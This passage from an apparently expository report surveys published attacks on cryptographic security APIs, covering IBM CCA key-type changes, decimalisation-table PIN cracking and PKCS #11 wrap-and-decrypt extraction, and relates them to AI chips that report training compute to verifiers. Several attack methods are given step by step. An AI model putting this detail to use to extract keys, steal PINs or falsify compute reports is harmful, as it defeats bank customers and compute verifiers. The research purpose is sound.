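3. He stores the check values in a table that his computer can search almost instantly.
4. On his own computer, he guesses a key, encrypts the fixed block under it, and looks for the result in the table. He repeats this until he finds a match.

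Each guess now tests 65,536 keys with roughly the computation needed to test one. Bond and Anderson divide 2^55 by 2^16 and get 2^39 guesses, about 5.5 × 10^11, which they say would take a few days on a home PC of the time. The later survey by Anderson and colleagues gives 2^40, which is the better average, though the factor of two makes little difference to the bank's security. If m keys are placed at random among N possibilities, a search finds the first after about N/(m + 1) guesses, which is 2^55 for one key and almost exactly 2^40 for 65,536.

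Bond and Anderson call this a *meet-in-the-middle attack* because the module and the attacker's computer work on the problem from opposite ends. The attack broke eight of the Visa module's nine key types.

Bond and Anderson also used a version of this attack on a real module from Prism, whose modules protect prepaid electricity meters. An operator loads the module's master key in shares, and after each share the module returns a test block encrypted under the key so far. Any user could keep XORing in further shares of their choice and collect a test block for each. In a few hours, this produced test blocks for 65,536 variants of the master key, each differing from it by a known amount. Finding any one variant was therefore enough to calculate the master key, and they extracted it.

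Limiting how many keys a user can generate is no remedy on a module that stores its keys externally, because the user can submit a random number as an encrypted key and the module will decrypt it to some other random number. DES keys include parity bits to catch errors, but a random number passes that check once in 256 tries on average, and some older modules corrected the parity themselves. Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, calls this technique conjuring keys from nowhere.

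### Changing a key's type on import

IBM designed CCA after the early bank modules and gave it a much more flexible type system. Each key has a *control vector*, a string of bits that describes what the key may do. The module XORs the control vector with the master key and encrypts the working key under the result, so it doesn't need a separate master key for each type. A key K of type CV is stored as E(KM ⊕ CV, K), with a readable copy of CV beside it. If a programmer changes the readable copy to a different type, the module decrypts with the wrong key and gets garbage.

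CCA uses the same method to move keys between banks. The two banks first share a *transport key*, T. The sender encrypts K under T ⊕ CV, and the receiver reverses this. To share T, the sending bank splits it into parts, which separate couriers carry to the receiving bank. Different people there enter the parts, and the module XORs them together to recover T.

A person who holds one part doesn't know T, but he can change T by a known amount if he alters his own part before entering it. Suppose he wants to import a PIN derivation key as an ordinary data key. Call the control vectors OLD and NEW. He XORs his part with OLD ⊕ NEW, so the module now holds a modified transport key:

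T′ = T ⊕ OLD ⊕ NEW

He then submits the encrypted PIN key and claims that its type is NEW. The module XORs the claimed type with the transport key it holds:

T′ ⊕ NEW = T ⊕ OLD ⊕ NEW ⊕ NEW = T ⊕ OLD

This is the key the sender used, so the decryption succeeds and the module stores the PIN key as a data key. For example, with four-bit strings, let T be 1010, OLD be 0011 and NEW be 0101. The sender encrypted under 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 1001. The attacker changes T to 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100, and the receiving module computes 1100 ⊕ 0101, which is also 1001.

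He can now encrypt account numbers with the standard data command and read off the PINs. IBM's manual described changing a key's type this way to import keys from older products. Bond notes that the manual didn't mention how easily someone could abuse the method.

This attack works only on keys that arrive from another module. Bond extended it by creating two related transport keys in the same module, one with permission to import and the other with permission to export. The attacker exports a key and reimports it as a different type. IBM recommended checking for transport keys that appear in both roles, but that check does not detect this pair because the two keys have different values and only the attacker knows how they are related.

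### Searching for half a key at a time

By the late 1990s DES keys were too short, and the industry was moving to *triple DES*. The common version uses a 112-bit key, far too long to search, made of two 56-bit halves, L and R. It encrypts with L, decrypts with R, then encrypts with L again. If L and R are equal, the decryption cancels one of the encryptions and the result is ordinary DES. Older equipment needed this, so CCA could generate *replicate* keys, whose two halves are the same.

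CCA encrypted the two halves separately. It labelled each as a left or right half, but recorded nothing about which left half belonged with which right half. Bond's attack works like this:

1. The attacker has the module generate 65,536 replicate keys and encrypt a test block under each.
2. He searches for two of them, as described above, and learns their values, X and Y. This takes about 2^41 guesses.
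3. He takes the encrypted left half of the first key and the encrypted right half of the second, and submits them together. The module accepts the pair as a normal triple-DES key, and he knows its value.
4. If the key has permission to export others, he exports the module's keys under it and decrypts them at home.

Even without searching for many keys at once, finding the two halves of a key separately takes 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 trials instead of 2^112, so doubling the key's length only doubled the work. Bond reports that CCA's type system had a way to distinguish replicate keys from true triple-DES keys but that, according to the manual, IBM had not implemented it.

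To recover a key marked as non-exportable, the attacker makes two copies of it, replacing the left half of one and the right half of the other with a half he knows. One search through the 2^56 possible halves then recovers both unknown halves. In 2001 that search needed special hardware or many volunteers' computers, though Bond points out that a single search could recover all the non-exportable keys together.

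### Clayton and Bond extract a key

Until then, the attack on the 4758 had been mostly theoretical. Clayton and Bond say in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that Bond's earlier attack did not account for how banks work. A bank might not let the same person both generate replicate keys and export other keys, and it might notice an attack that took weeks. They therefore designed and ran a version that a single insider could carry out.

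Their web page, the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, lists what it took:

- about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the device (their paper describes a single 10-minute session)
- one person with permission to combine key parts
- a $995 circuit board from Altera
- about two days of searching

The board carried an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure, and Clayton and Bond used it to guess DES keys. It was 20 times faster than an 800 MHz PC, according to the review copy of *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*. *Using Low-cost Cryptographic Hardware to "Rob a Bank"* (Clayton, 2002) gives the speed as 33 million keys a second. At that rate, trying 2^40 keys takes 9.25 hours and trying 2^56 would take 69.2 years. The PC would have needed almost eight days for 2^40 keys, but Clayton and Bond wanted to finish within a few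 days to avoid being caught by the bank's intrusion detection.

The attack made a 4758 running CCA export any of CCA's DES and triple-DES keys to the attacker. It recovered unknown keys from a real device, which is good evidence that it works. It is limited evidence about who could carry it out, since the attacker has to be an insider who can reach the card and already has a sensitive permission. He doesn't need an accomplice, however, even though dual control was meant to require one.

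The attack did not contradict the 4758's Level 4 certificate, which did not cover CCA.

IBM released CCA version 2.41 in February 2002 with changes aimed at this attack. Previously, the last person to enter a key part could alter the key while completing it. In the new version, a user can be allowed to test and complete a key but not to modify it. IBM also stopped users from turning replicate keys into ordinary ones on import, and from exporting ordinary keys under replicate keys. According to the University of Cambridge page, the new version is much safer.

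IBM also added settings that switch the fixes off, for banks that wanted to upgrade for other reasons. Two cards with the same certificate, hardware and software version (2.41) could therefore differ in whether one insider could take all the keys. A remote verifier who knew only the software version could not tell them apart.

### Two new commands

The problem recurred three years later in CCA version 2.5, which added two commands for sending keys and PINs securely to the chips on bank cards. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) showed how an operator could use these commands to learn the keys and PINs they were meant to protect.

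Card manufacturers use different message formats, so the command for keys has the caller supply a *template* of up to 4,096 bytes of text and an *offset*, the position in the template where the module inserts the secret key. The module then encrypts the whole message under a second key reserved for messages to cards.

DES works on blocks of eight bytes. An operator can fill the template with any text he likes and have the module insert a key in the last block. If he then cuts off the last encrypted block, he is left with his text encrypted under a key he doesn't know.

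With that ability he can find a secret key one byte at a time:

1. He has the module encrypt 256 blocks. Each contains seven zero bytes followed by a different one of the 256 possible values of a byte, and he keeps a table of the results.
2. He asks the module to insert the secret key into a template of zeros with an offset of 7. The first block now contains seven zeros and the first byte of the key.
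3. He looks up the encrypted first block in his table, which tells him that byte.
4. He makes a new table with six zeros, the byte he has just learned, and every possible next byte. He moves the offset to 6 and finds the second byte in the same way.

Adida and colleagues count 256 queries for each byte. Finding a 16-byte triple-DES key therefore takes about 4,096 queries and doesn't require a $995 board. Without the command, it would take 2^112 guesses.

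This evidence is weaker than Clayton and Bond's, because Adida and colleagues worked from IBM's manual and do not report a test on a device. Recovering a key also requires the module to accept an offset that isn't a multiple of eight. Adida and colleagues think this is likely, because the manual requires the message length to be a multiple of eight bytes but has no such rule for the offset. Their method of encrypting chosen text doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is enough to send a false key to a card.

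The designer of the Visa module told Anderson and colleagues that his device was secure when he sold it to Visa and that commands added later made it insecure. He had an interest in believing this, but the two CCA commands fit his account. A new command can combine with any of the old ones, so an evaluator who approved CCA version 2.41 would have had to re-examine the whole command set for version 2.5.

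### True answers that reveal the PIN

All the attacks above make a module misuse a key. Bond and a colleague found another attack, which uses the same method as the one on the clerk in the safe. It leaves the keys where they are and uses only the module's accurate results when it checks whether a PIN is correct.

An encrypted account number is written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and A to F, but a cash machine's keypad has only 0 to 9. Banks therefore take the first four digits and convert them with a *decimalisation table*. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5, so if the encrypted account number begins 3F7C, the PIN is 3572. If a customer chooses their own PIN, the bank stores an *offset*, unencrypted, which is the digit-by-digit difference between the chosen PIN and the original.

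In many modules the caller supplied the decimalisation table with each request, because nobody thought of it as sensitive. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) showed that a false table changes what the module's answer means. Suppose a programmer sends a table that turns 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0, and asks whether the PIN is 0000. The module answers yes if none of the PIN's four digits is 7, and no otherwise.

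With ten such questions, the programmer can identify all the digits in the PIN and then has to find their order. This simple method takes about 24 guesses on average and at most 46. In a better method, the programmer chooses each table and trial PIN so that "yes" and "no" are as close to equally likely as possible.

| Method | Average guesses per PIN | PINs in a 30-minute lunch break |
|---|---|---|
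| Trying PINs one after another | 5,000 | About 24 |
| False tables, with the questions chosen adaptively | 15 | About 7,000 |

No method could do much better, because finding one of 10,000 possible PINs takes an average of at least 13.3 yes-or-no answers (2^13.3 is about 10,000). With a withdrawal limit of £300 a card, Bond and Zieliński estimate that an attacker could expose £2.1 million in a lunch break, compared with £7,200 by plain guessing. One person would struggle to collect it all, but they think he could withdraw £30,000 to £50,000 a day.

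The module takes trial PINs only in encrypted form, and the programmer may have no way to encrypt 0000. Bond and Zieliński therefore designed another version of the attack that uses the customer's own encrypted PIN, captured as it arrives from a cash machine. Suppose the PIN is 1583. The programmer sends the normal table with one change, so that 8 becomes 9, and the module rejects the PIN, which shows that it contains an 8. He then adjusts the offset by one in each position in turn. The module accepts the PIN when he adjusts the third digit, so the 8 must be there. This version needs 16.5 guesses on average.

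The attack worked in a test on a 4758 running CCA 2.41. IBM had released that version a year earlier to fix the problems with keys, but the fixes did not affect this attack.

A module could require the standard table, but some banks use their own. Bond and Zieliński found that a general check for suspicious tables would not stop the version of the attack that changes only one digit, so the module would have to accept only tables that an authorised person had cryptographically protected.

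Anderson and colleagues describe another leak of this kind, which Jolyon Clulow discovered. One standard format XORs the PIN with part of the account number before encrypting it. To check a PIN, the module decrypts it, XORs it with the account number that the caller supplies, and reports an error if any digit is above 9. This catches corrupted data, but it also lets a caller supply false account numbers and see which ones cause errors. If a false number has the effect of XORing a PIN digit with 8, the digit passes only if it is 0, 1, 8 or 9. If the effect is to XOR it with 10, the digit passes only if it is 2, 3, 8 or 9. Several such tests narrow each digit the caller can reach to two possibilities, and further tricks give the exact PIN.

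An AI chip that reports only whether a training run exceeded a compute threshold would have the same weakness if inspectors could choose the threshold. They could work out the exact amount of compute used with a few dozen queries.

### Whether criminals have used these attacks

The research papers show that several of the attacks work. Bond and Anderson took a master key from a Prism module, Clayton and Bond took keys from a 4758, and Bond and Zieliński took PINs from the same model. Papers about devices are unlikely to show whether thieves have done the same.

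Bond and Anderson mention in passing that someone compromised a key shared between banks, which allowed a programmer to extract PIN derivation keys. This is close to the attacks described here, but they do not name the bank, give a date or the size of any loss, or say that any money was stolen. I count it as weak evidence of criminal use.

The story of the programmer and the managing director's PIN is better documented, since Anderson had designed the module and dealt with the bank. It shows that an ordinary employee could discover this kind of flaw without help from researchers. The programmer reported the flaw, so the story isn't evidence of theft.

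Anderson and colleagues also describe a real theft that used a related flaw. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of their card. After fifteen years, criminals learned to replace the account number on their own card with a victim's and withdraw the victim's money using their own PIN. The bank had failed to tie the PIN to the account, much as CCA failed to tie together the two halves of a key. But the criminals altered cards and did not need a module's commands, so the theft supports only the broader point that thieves eventually find failures of this type.

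A shortage of reported cases would not be very reassuring, because the attack is hard to detect. Bond and Zieliński say that banks don't necessarily keep central records of PIN checks, and that 15 extra checks would be hard to spot among millions. Even a bank that raises an alarm after three wrong PINs in a row might miss the extra checks, because a programmer can run them just before the customer's own transactions, which reset the count. The customer would see only a withdrawal he did not make.

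### The reply that procedures limit the danger

Bond reports that IBM advised banks to stop anyone from obtaining the related keys that the type-changing attack requires. This advice is limited but reasonable. Outsiders and most employees can't send commands to a bank's module, and Bond agrees that the best configuration of CCA's access controls prevents the attack. The Register's *How to get an ATM PIN in 15 guesses* (2003) reports that Bond took a similar view of decimalisation tables, saying that the risk comes from a corrupt insider and that the best short-term defence is to prevent unauthorised changes to the table.

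The procedures have to be right, and IBM left much of that to the banks. According to Bond, IBM's manual did not explain what controls a bank should use when people enter key parts, though IBM intended to correct this. Splitting a key among five people also gave less protection than a bank might assume. In CCA, everyone after the first person used the same command, so the first person and any one of the others could load a false key without the other three.

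IBM also suggested testing each key's integrity on import. Bond and Anderson asked who would do the testing. If the person who enters the last part of the key also tests it, he can approve his own alteration. If everyone who uses the key has to test it, a dishonest user can collude with any dishonest part-holder, and adding people to either group makes such a pair easier to find. Even if everyone tests honestly, the last part-holder can create two keys, submit the true one for testing, and keep the altered one. A test helps only if the module blocks the use and release of a key until the key passes.

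Some versions of the older Visa module did this well. Three officials stood around the machine while one turned a metal key. The module then printed a cryptographic key in three parts with a common check value, and the receiving bank's module activated the key only if the parts matched that value. Bond and Anderson call this a model of good practice. So procedures can protect a module, especially when the hardware enforces them and everyone is in the same room.

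Procedures can't help as much with PIN checks, because the bank's ordinary software has to be able to request those all day. IBM evidently didn't think procedures were enough against the CCA attacks either, since it changed the CCA software after Clayton and Bond published their work.

The defence mostly fails for an AI chip, because an owner who wants to falsify a report employs all the security officers, writes the access rules and can tell everyone to cooperate. Unless the verifier's own staff hold some of the permissions, both people required for dual control work for that owner.

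## PKCS #11: one standard interface on many devices

The Visa module and IBM's CCA had separate command sets, so an attacker who moved from one to the other had to start again. Many other devices, including smartcards, USB security tokens and HSMs, share a command set called PKCS #11. It has been a standard since 1995, and OASIS, an industry standards body, now maintains it. By the time Clulow published *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003), products from IBM, nCipher and Thales supported it, as did the Mozilla browser. Clulow also found the leak through PIN error messages.

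A shared standard saves programmers from writing new software for every device and makes it easier for customers to change suppliers. But if the standard permits a harmful sequence of commands, every device that correctly implements the standard permits it too. A stronger enclosure or a higher certification level does not prevent this, because the device is doing what the standard allows.

### Keys and their attributes

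Software outside a PKCS #11 device isn't supposed to have direct access to secret keys. It refers to each key by a *handle*, a number that reveals nothing about the key, and the device does the cryptography internally. Each key also has *attributes*, which serve a similar purpose to CCA's control vectors.

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitive | The device must not reveal the key in readable form |
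| Extractable | The device may export the key in encrypted form |
| Wrap, unwrap | The key may encrypt other keys for export, or decrypt them on import |
| Encrypt, decrypt | The key may encrypt or decrypt ordinary data |

*Wrapping* a key means encrypting it under another key so that it can leave the device. Customers need a way to do this because otherwise they would lose their keys if the device broke.

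Two of the attributes can change in only one direction, so nobody can make a sensitive key non-sensitive or an unextractable key extractable. The standard's designers concluded that sensitive keys would stay safe even if an attacker stole a user's PIN or took over the host computer, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, found the same assurance in the standard's 2014 usage guide, published eleven years after Clulow showed how to extract such a key.

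### Two keys and two commands

Let K1 be the key the attacker wants. K1 is sensitive and extractable, as a key that needs a backup would be. Let K2 be a key with both the *wrap* and *decrypt* attributes. The attacker has handles for both keys but doesn't know the value of either.

| Command | The attacker sends | The device returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap | The handles of K1 and K2 | E(K2, K1), which is K1 encrypted under K2 |
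| Decrypt | E(K2, K1) and the handle of K2 | K1 |

For a small example, let exclusive-or stand in for the cipher, with K1 = 1011 and K2 = 0110. Wrapping K1 with K2 gives 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Decrypting the result with K2 gives 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011, which is K1.

The device follows the specification both times. The first command is legitimate because K1 is extractable and K2 may wrap other keys, and K1 leaves the device only in encrypted form. The second is legitimate because K2 may also decrypt data. The device can't distinguish an encrypted key from other data, because both are just strings of bytes. The *sensitive* attribute makes the device refuse direct requests to read K1, but the attacker never makes one. K1 is still marked sensitive after he has a copy of it, so the designers' statement was true only of the attribute.

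Clulow conceded that this attack doesn't work on an unextractable key, because the device would reject the first command. A chip's report-signing key could be made unextractable if nobody ever needs to back it up.

However, he also found attacks that need no export at all. PKCS #11 has a command that derives new keys from old ones, and one version of it XORs the old key with data that the caller chooses. Suppose the target is a triple-DES key with three separate parts, k1, k2 and k3, which the device applies in that order. The attacker derives a second key that is the same except that its first part is k1 ⊕ Δ, where he chose Δ. He then has the device encrypt a block P under the original key and decrypt the result under the altered one. The steps that use k2 and k3 cancel, which leaves:

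P′ = D(k1 ⊕ Δ, E(k1, P))

Here D means decryption. The attacker knows everything in this equation except k1, so he can search for k1 alone. That takes about 2^56 attempts, although the whole key has 168 bits. Clulow pointed out that this attack does contradict the designers' claim about sensitive and unextractable keys.

### Why forbidding one combination fails

The obvious repair for the two-command attack is to stop any key from having both *wrap* and *decrypt*. Focardi and Luccio describe several ways around such a rule:

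- The attacker wraps K1 while K2 has the *wrap* attribute, then removes *wrap*, adds *decrypt*, and decrypts the result. K2 never has both attributes at the same time.
- If the device remembers which attributes K2 used to have, he exports K2 and imports it again as a decryption key. The device treats the copy as a new key with a new handle.
- He can put the two copies on different devices, so that one device wraps K1 and the other decrypts it. Neither device holds a key with a forbidden combination.
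- He can also work in the opposite direction with a key that has *encrypt* and *unwrap*. He makes up a key on his own computer, has the device encrypt it as ordinary data, and imports the result as a wrapped key. He gives this key the *wrap* attribute, wraps K1 under it, and decrypts K1 at home.

Clulow found an even simpler attack. PKCS #11 let a caller wrap a key under any public key, so an attacker could generate a key pair, have the device wrap the target key under the public key, and decrypt the result with the private key.

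Copies are a problem because a wrapped key carries no record of its attributes, so whoever imports it can choose new ones. Clulow called this a fundamental design flaw. A manufacturer can forbid dangerous combinations of attributes on its own devices, but if it alone changes the format of wrapped keys, its devices can no longer exchange keys with those of other manufacturers.

Version 2.20 of the standard added a partial remedy. A user can mark a key so that only a *trusted* key may wrap it, and only the security officer, who administers the device, can declare a key trusted. But the marking is optional, and Focardi and Luccio complain that the documentation doesn't explain how to create or manage trusted keys. They proved that one way of using the feature is safe if the security officer and the people who manage the trusted keys behave correctly, but the owner of an AI chip would normally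 employ those people.

Their proof also covers only the secrecy of keys. Someone who can send commands to an HSM can still use its keys to sign or decrypt anything, and the usage guide accepts this. Focardi and Luccio think the guarantee is still valuable, because an authority that signs certificates can lock out an intruder and revoke what the intruder signed, whereas a stolen key would force it to revoke every certificate it ever issued.

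Protecting the key is not enough for compute reporting, because an owner can get a false report signed without stealing it. The chip would need a command that signs only what the meter has measured, instead of PKCS #11's general signing command.

### A search for attacks on real tokens

Clulow worked from the text of the standard, and manufacturers may leave out commands or add restrictions of their own. To find out what real devices did, Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens*, built a tool called Tookan. It works in three stages:

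1. It sends commands to a token to learn which functions the token supports and what restrictions it applies, and builds a model of the token from the answers.
2. A *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach, searches the model for a sequence of commands that reveals a protected key.
3. Tookan runs that sequence on the token itself.

The last stage matters because a model can be wrong. If the token rejects the sequence, the attack existed only in the model.

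The team tested 17 commercially available tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. In a talk with the same title, Steel (2011), a member of the team, updated the figures to ten vulnerable and eight restricted tokens out of 18. Secgroup, the security group in Venice that co-developed Tookan, reports that every device that could wrap a sensitive key was open to attack. The tokens that passed lacked that function. One of them, a Gemalto smartcard, could not generate or use symmetric keys, contrary to its specification, and the team suspected that their copy was faulty.

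Secgroup's list of results also gives the first attack that Tookan found on each of the ten vulnerable tokens.

| First attack found | Tokens | Does this behaviour break the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap a key, then decrypt it with the same key | 2 | No |
| Wrap under a public key, then decrypt with the matching private key | 1 | No |
| Ask for a sensitive key and receive it in readable form | 6 | Yes |
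| Ask for an unextractable key and receive it in readable form | 1 | Yes |

I would have expected the standard's design flaws to dominate this list, but the first flaw Tookan found on seven tokens was cruder. These devices returned a protected key on request. They may also have had design flaws, since several tokens had more than one weakness. Sata's DKey was vulnerable to all five kinds of attack that the team looked for.

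An evaluator can catch the cruder failures by marking a key as sensitive and checking whether the device still reveals it on request. This test wouldn't catch the wrap-and-decrypt attack, because each command gives the correct answer when tested separately.

It is unclear how many of the ten held FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificates. Secgroup lists manufacturers and models but no certificates, and a model name isn't enough to determine whether a device was certified, because a certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware. The study is strong evidence that commercial tokens of the time were weak, but it doesn't show whether certified tokens did any better.

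The researchers gave manufacturers at least five months' notice before publishing. At least one manufacturer then updated its PKCS #11 driver but not the device's firmware, according to secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens*. The driver runs on the host computer, so the researchers then looked for attacks that bypass it by sending low-level commands directly to the token. A restriction that exists only in the driver would be nearly useless on an AI chip, because the chip's owner controls the host.

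### Exploits that fit themselves to the device

Whether an attack on PKCS #11 works depends on which keys a device holds and what each key may be used for. Some known attacks combine six commands and three keys, so a program written to attack one customer's device may fail on another's. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs* (Biehl and Künnemann, 2024) automated adapting such programs.

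Biehl and Künnemann started with ProVerif, a program that searches a logical model of an interface for ways an attacker could learn a secret. They attached a short piece of code to each step an attacker can take in the model. When ProVerif finds an attack, their extension fills in the details of the keys involved and joins the pieces of code into a working program.

The tests covered three interfaces: PKCS #11 on a software token, the YubiHSM 2 (a general-purpose HSM from Yubico), and the cryptographic functions that web browsers offer to websites. The generated programs worked in all 18 experiments. Finding an attack took less than 0.04 seconds for each PKCS #11 configuration, at most 40 seconds for the YubiHSM 2, and about 1.5 to 5 minutes for the browser interface.

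In one of the PKCS #11 experiments, no key on the device had both the *wrap* and *decrypt* attributes. The attack program generated a new key with both and used that, so an administrator who had checked every existing key would have missed the problem.

Biehl and Künnemann designed every configuration to have a vulnerable key, so these results show how quickly a search can find an existing flaw, but not how common such flaws are. The software token also lacked the trusted-key feature, so the PKCS #11 experiments give no evidence about devices that use it.

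The YubiHSM 2 protects wrapped keys better, because Yubico's designers had learned from PKCS #11. A wrapped key includes its attributes in a form that nobody can alter without the wrapping key, and the device's ordinary decryption commands can't open it. All the attacks on the device therefore worked only if the attacker already knew the value of a wrapping key.

Such an attacker could still gain permissions he was not supposed to have. In one experiment, he was not allowed to create a wrapping key on the device, but he knew the value of a key that could import others. He made a new wrapping key on his own computer, gave it the permissions he wanted, encrypted it under the key he knew, and imported it. He could then use it to export the target key. Biehl and Künnemann say the device's permissions interact in so many ways that attacks like this are hard to find by inspection.

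An undergraduate built the models for all three interfaces in two months, whereas the formal validation of Miniboot was a far bigger job. The comparison is a little unfair because Miniboot's designers had to show that no attack existed, while Biehl and Künnemann needed to find only one. But it suggests that a laboratory could search a command set for attacks even where a full proof would take too much work.

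### The standard in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had long asked for a safer way to wrap keys. A 2016 proposal to OASIS would have encrypted each key together with its attributes, much as the YubiHSM 2 does. Focardi and Luccio reported in 2021 that the proposed method still wasn't part of the standard, and that version 3.0, the latest at the time, didn't mention the known attacks.

Version 3.2 adds a command for *authenticated* unwrapping, which lets a device detect that someone has altered or forged a wrapped key (Bong 2025, an editor's draft). OASIS issued version 3.2 as a committee specification in November 2025, and the public review required before it can become a full OASIS standard ended on 17 May 2026. Mozilla has been adding the new functions, including authenticated wrapping, to its cryptographic library. OASIS has replaced the 2014 usage guide that Focardi and Luccio criticised.

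A new command doesn't protect a device that still accepts the old ones, since an attacker will use whichever is weaker. Manufacturers have good reason to keep the old commands because existing software depends on them. Cloud companies that rent out HSMs have to support any customer's PKCS #11 application, so they can't switch off functions to suit one customer. A buyer who reads that a device "supports PKCS #11 version 3.2" would therefore still need to know which commands it refuses.

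AI chips have no such old software for compute reporting, so their designers could leave out dangerous commands from the start. If several manufacturers adopted a common reporting interface, one careful analysis could serve all of them, but a mistake in the interface would also affect them all, possibly after they had installed millions of chips.

### A coding flaw in a certified module

Two cases involving HSMs sold under the SafeNet name show the difference between a flaw in the standard and a flaw in one manufacturer's code.

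In 2015 Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that a logged-in user could extract keys from SafeNet's Luna modules. *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (Bédrune and Campana, 2019) explains that one method used a standard PKCS #11 command that makes a short key from some of the bits of a longer one. An attacker can use it to divide a 256-bit key into 16 pieces of 16 bits, each with only 65,536 possible values. Guessing every piece separately takes at most about a million attempts, compared with 2^256 for the whole key. The command worked as the standard specifies, and Clulow had warned about it in 2003. SafeNet switched off the weak functions in the default configuration.

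Bédrune and Campana studied a different module, which had FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 3. They worked for Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. Their paper doesn't name the module, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that the manufacturer, Gemalto, confirmed it was the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. CERT-EU is the computer security response team for EU institutions.

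Within a few weeks the researchers found that someone with access to the host computer but no password could take complete control of the module and copy every secret in it. Ledger's summary of the work (2019) lists 14 vulnerabilities, all errors in how the manufacturer's code handled memory. A separate mistake in the firmware signature check let an attacker install a backdoor that survived later updates.

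Epoxy resin covered the module's components, and sensors would trigger it to erase the key that protected its stored secrets if somebody opened or moved the card. The attack came through the command interface, so it didn't set off the sensors.

PKCS #11 didn't require these errors, so another manufacturer's module could offer exactly the same commands without them. However, any module that offered the key-splitting command in its standard form would share the Luna's weakness. Gemalto could fix the ProtectServer by correcting its code, but SafeNet had to disable part of the standard on the Luna to protect its customers. A proof that the standard's commands are safe would have helped with the Luna but not with the ProtectServer, whose code didn't do what the standard described.

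Ledger sells security products and benefits from the attention such findings bring, but the manufacturer accepted the findings and issued patches. Guillemet (2019), Ledger's chief security officer, writes in *Improving the old fashioned bank security standards* that the flaws were in the implementation and don't call HSMs in general into question. Bédrune and Campana warn that security may vary greatly between manufacturers, and even between models from the same one.

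They are more critical of the certificates, which they think don't necessarily reflect what users expect. They write that standards such as FIPS and Common Criteria don't seem to take software attacks seriously enough. CERT-EU similarly concluded that validation against a well-known standard doesn't guarantee that a module is secure. Smith and colleagues had noticed the same gap in FIPS twenty years earlier.

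According to Bédrune and Campana, Gemalto only partly fixed the signature check, because an attacker could reinstall older firmware on the module and exploit the original mistake. The owner of an AI chip could try the same thing. The chip itself would have to refuse older firmware, because software that the owner had replaced could report whatever version number the verifier expected.

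## Attempts to give assurance for the interface itself

A laboratory can't test every sequence of commands, even on a modest interface, so to certify the interface it would need an argument that also covers untested sequences. Formal proof can supply such an argument in principle, and IBM used it for Miniboot's 13 commands. Researchers have since applied it to bank modules and to PKCS #11. Standards bodies and data-centre companies have tried written requirements and independent reviews.

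### Commands as rules

The usual method begins with a list of what the attacker knows. Each command becomes a rule that lets him learn a certain output if he knows certain inputs. Operations he can do on his own computer, such as XORing two values, become rules as well. He can apply the rules in any order and as often as he likes, and each result is added to the list. A program then searches for a sequence of rules that would add something forbidden, such as a customer's PIN.

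In 1992, Longley and Rigby published an automatic search for flaws in key management, and Focardi and Luccio credit them with the first true API attack. Nobody identified the target device at the time, but it later turned out to be an Eracom HSM that banks were using in the cash machine network.

Youn, Adida and colleagues (2005), in *Robbing the Bank with a Theorem Prover*, gave a general-purpose theorem prover called OTTER rules for the Visa module and for CCA. Bond's attack on the Visa module's key types, in which an account number passes for a key, takes only a few lines to encode:

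- The attacker knows the account number A and E(KM, P), the PIN derivation key in the encrypted form that the bank stores.
- If he knows x, he can learn E(KM2, x), by entering x as a communications key.
- If he knows E(KM2, x) and E(KM, y), he can learn E(y, x), by sending a communications key to a cash machine.
- He must never learn E(P, A), which is the PIN.

Substituting A for x in the first rule gives E(KM2, A). Substituting A for x and P for y in the second gives E(P, A). OTTER found this in a fraction of a second, after generating 215 logical statements.

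The speed isn't very impressive, since Youn and colleagues already knew the attack and described only the two commands it needs. Their work on CCA is better evidence. They first modelled three commands and found a known attack that produces PINs. Then they added three more to see whether irrelevant commands would hinder the search. OTTER found the same attack and a second one, which reveals the PIN derivation key. Bond had discovered this second attack earlier by hand, but the team had not meant to include it in the model.

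Someone has to specify the forbidden result before a search can begin. This is fairly easy for a bank module, because nobody should learn a PIN or a key. It is harder for a chip that reports training compute. Suppose the policy for the flawed chip described earlier, on which opening a new job resets the count, is that it never signs a number other than the meter's reading. A tool would prove that the chip obeys this policy, but the owner could still train for a month and present a report covering one hour as if it covered the whole month. The policy has to forbid any set of reports that the verifier would accept as complete but that adds up to less than the work done.

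### When a search finds nothing

A program may fail to find an attack only because it searched in the wrong places. OTTER's plain version never finished on CCA because it kept building useless terms, such as a public constant repeatedly encrypted under another constant. Youn and colleagues therefore stopped the modelled attacker from encrypting anything already encrypted, which they conceded might hide some attacks.

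They also switched on a shortcut that rewrites equivalent expressions into one standard form. With six commands in the model, OTTER then generated 892,019 statements but missed the attack the team already knew about, because the standard form no longer matched the pattern that a rule required. They fixed this by splitting the rule in two, and the final version found the attack in 0.2 seconds. An evaluator who didn't already know about the attack would have had no reason to make the fix.

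Proving that no attack exists takes a different kind of argument. Courant and Monin, in *Defending the Bank with a Proof Assistant* (2006), point out that an attack is a finite list of steps, whereas its absence is a claim about infinitely many sequences. They handled this by defining a set of "unclassified" values that would do no harm if everyone knew them. They then had to show three things:

1. Everything the attacker knows at the start is in the set.
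2. Any command, given inputs from the set, returns an output that is also in the set.
3. None of the secrets is in the set.

If all three are true, no sequence of any length can reach a secret, because each step leaves the attacker inside the set. Courant and Monin checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they believe it was the first such proof for a security API.

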